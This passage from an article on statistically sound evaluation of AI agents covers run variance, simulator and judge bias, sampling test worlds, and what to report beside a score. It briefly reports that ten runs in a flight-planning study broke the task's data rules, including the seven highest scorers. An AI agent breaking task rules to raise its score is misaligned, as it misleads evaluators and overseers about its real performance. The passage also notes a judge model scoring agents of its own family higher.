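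Runs that start from identical conditions can still diverge later. In another test, the search could also ask the model for new programs during the run. Eight runs with the same stored programs and random seed had a standard deviation of 1.86 puzzles, and 23 of the 120 puzzles got different scores between runs. A refund desk with fixed facts and a live simulator would also vary between runs, so even a paired comparison needs repeats.

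### Errors that more runs cannot remove

More runs reduce random error, but they don't remove bias caused by a faulty simulator. Suppose a refund is possible in 70% of runs, and agents A and B are equally good, each succeeding in 90% of those runs. Both should then have a pass rate of 63%. But A writes the amount as 80.00 and B writes it as 80, and the simulator wrongly rejects one in ten of B's valid refunds because of that format. B's pass rate falls to 56.7%. After 10,000 runs, the evaluator will have a precise estimate of the 6.3-point gap, but the simulator causes all of it.

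In general, the expected squared error of a measured gap is

bias² + variance / number of runs

and only the second part shrinks. Pairing doesn't help either, since the simulator treats the two agents' calls differently in the same world. Finding the error takes other evidence, such as a comparison with coded responses, a reading of the logs or a second simulator. The simulator swap that more than halved eight agents' average score would never have shown up as noise in repeated runs with one simulator.

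Graders have biases too. In *MM-ToolSandBox*, repeated gradings by the same judge had a standard deviation below one point, but replacing the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, with a Qwen model raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 48.8% to 58.5%. The order of the agents hardly changed. However, compared with a Gemini judge, the Qwen judge scored Qwen agents 6.8 points higher on average and other agents 1.3 points higher. Someone comparing a Qwen agent with a close rival could have repeated the grading many times with the Qwen judge alone and not noticed this bias.

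Results from one frozen world don't show how the agents would compare in other worlds. If the frozen world allows refunds, the original agents A and B differ by 10 points, and if it doesn't, both score zero in every run. Both results are accurate for their own world, but neither matches the 7-point gap across all worlds. Wang similarly points out that repeating a benchmark's questions can't show how the score would change with other, equally good questions. This limit matters less when people care only about those particular questions.

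The effect can be large. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka tested the flight study's finished programs on flights from the following year, only a third of the improvement remained. Their 52 runs per pairing had measured the improvement precisely, but only for the original year.

For an error bar that covers more than one world, the evaluator has to sample the worlds at random from a described range.

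### What to report beside a score

Suppose the shop draws 300 worlds from its old mix and stores the facts of each before testing. Agents A and B each run twice in every world. A report could then include the following, with invented results that match the earlier figures:

| What to report | Refund desk |
|---|---|
| Each score with a 95% interval | A: 63% (58% to 68%); B: 56% (51% to 61%) |
| The paired difference with its interval | 7.0 points (3.6 to 10.4) |
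| The number of worlds and of runs in each | 300 shared worlds, two runs per agent in each |
| How the worlds were chosen | Random draws from a published list of dates and windows |
| Variance between and within worlds | A: 0.170 and 0.063; B: 0.134 and 0.112 |
| Grader noise | Regrading 100 logs changed one verdict |
| Discarded runs, with reasons | Four, all repeated after the simulator failed |
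| Versions and settings | Agent, simulator, simulated user, grader and specification |

The paired difference needs its own row because readers can't work out its interval from the two scores. That interval excludes zero, which is evidence that the agents differ, even though their separate intervals overlap.

The hashes from the logs belong in the report too. *ERRAND* (2026), a study of agents' memory, compares only runs with matching hashes. It notes that matching hashes guarantee the same world but not the same result, because the models' sampling still varies.

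Discarding even a few runs can change a study's result if it reports only the best run. In the main part of the flight study, 10 of the 312 runs, including the seven with the highest scores, broke the task's data rules. Excluding those 10 lowered the best score from 0.829 to 0.770 but hardly changed the spread between the pairings' averages.

For an agent that will do the same job many times, it's also useful to report the share of tasks it solves on every one of several attempts. One agent that Bjarnason and colleagues tested solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt. It solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% all five times.
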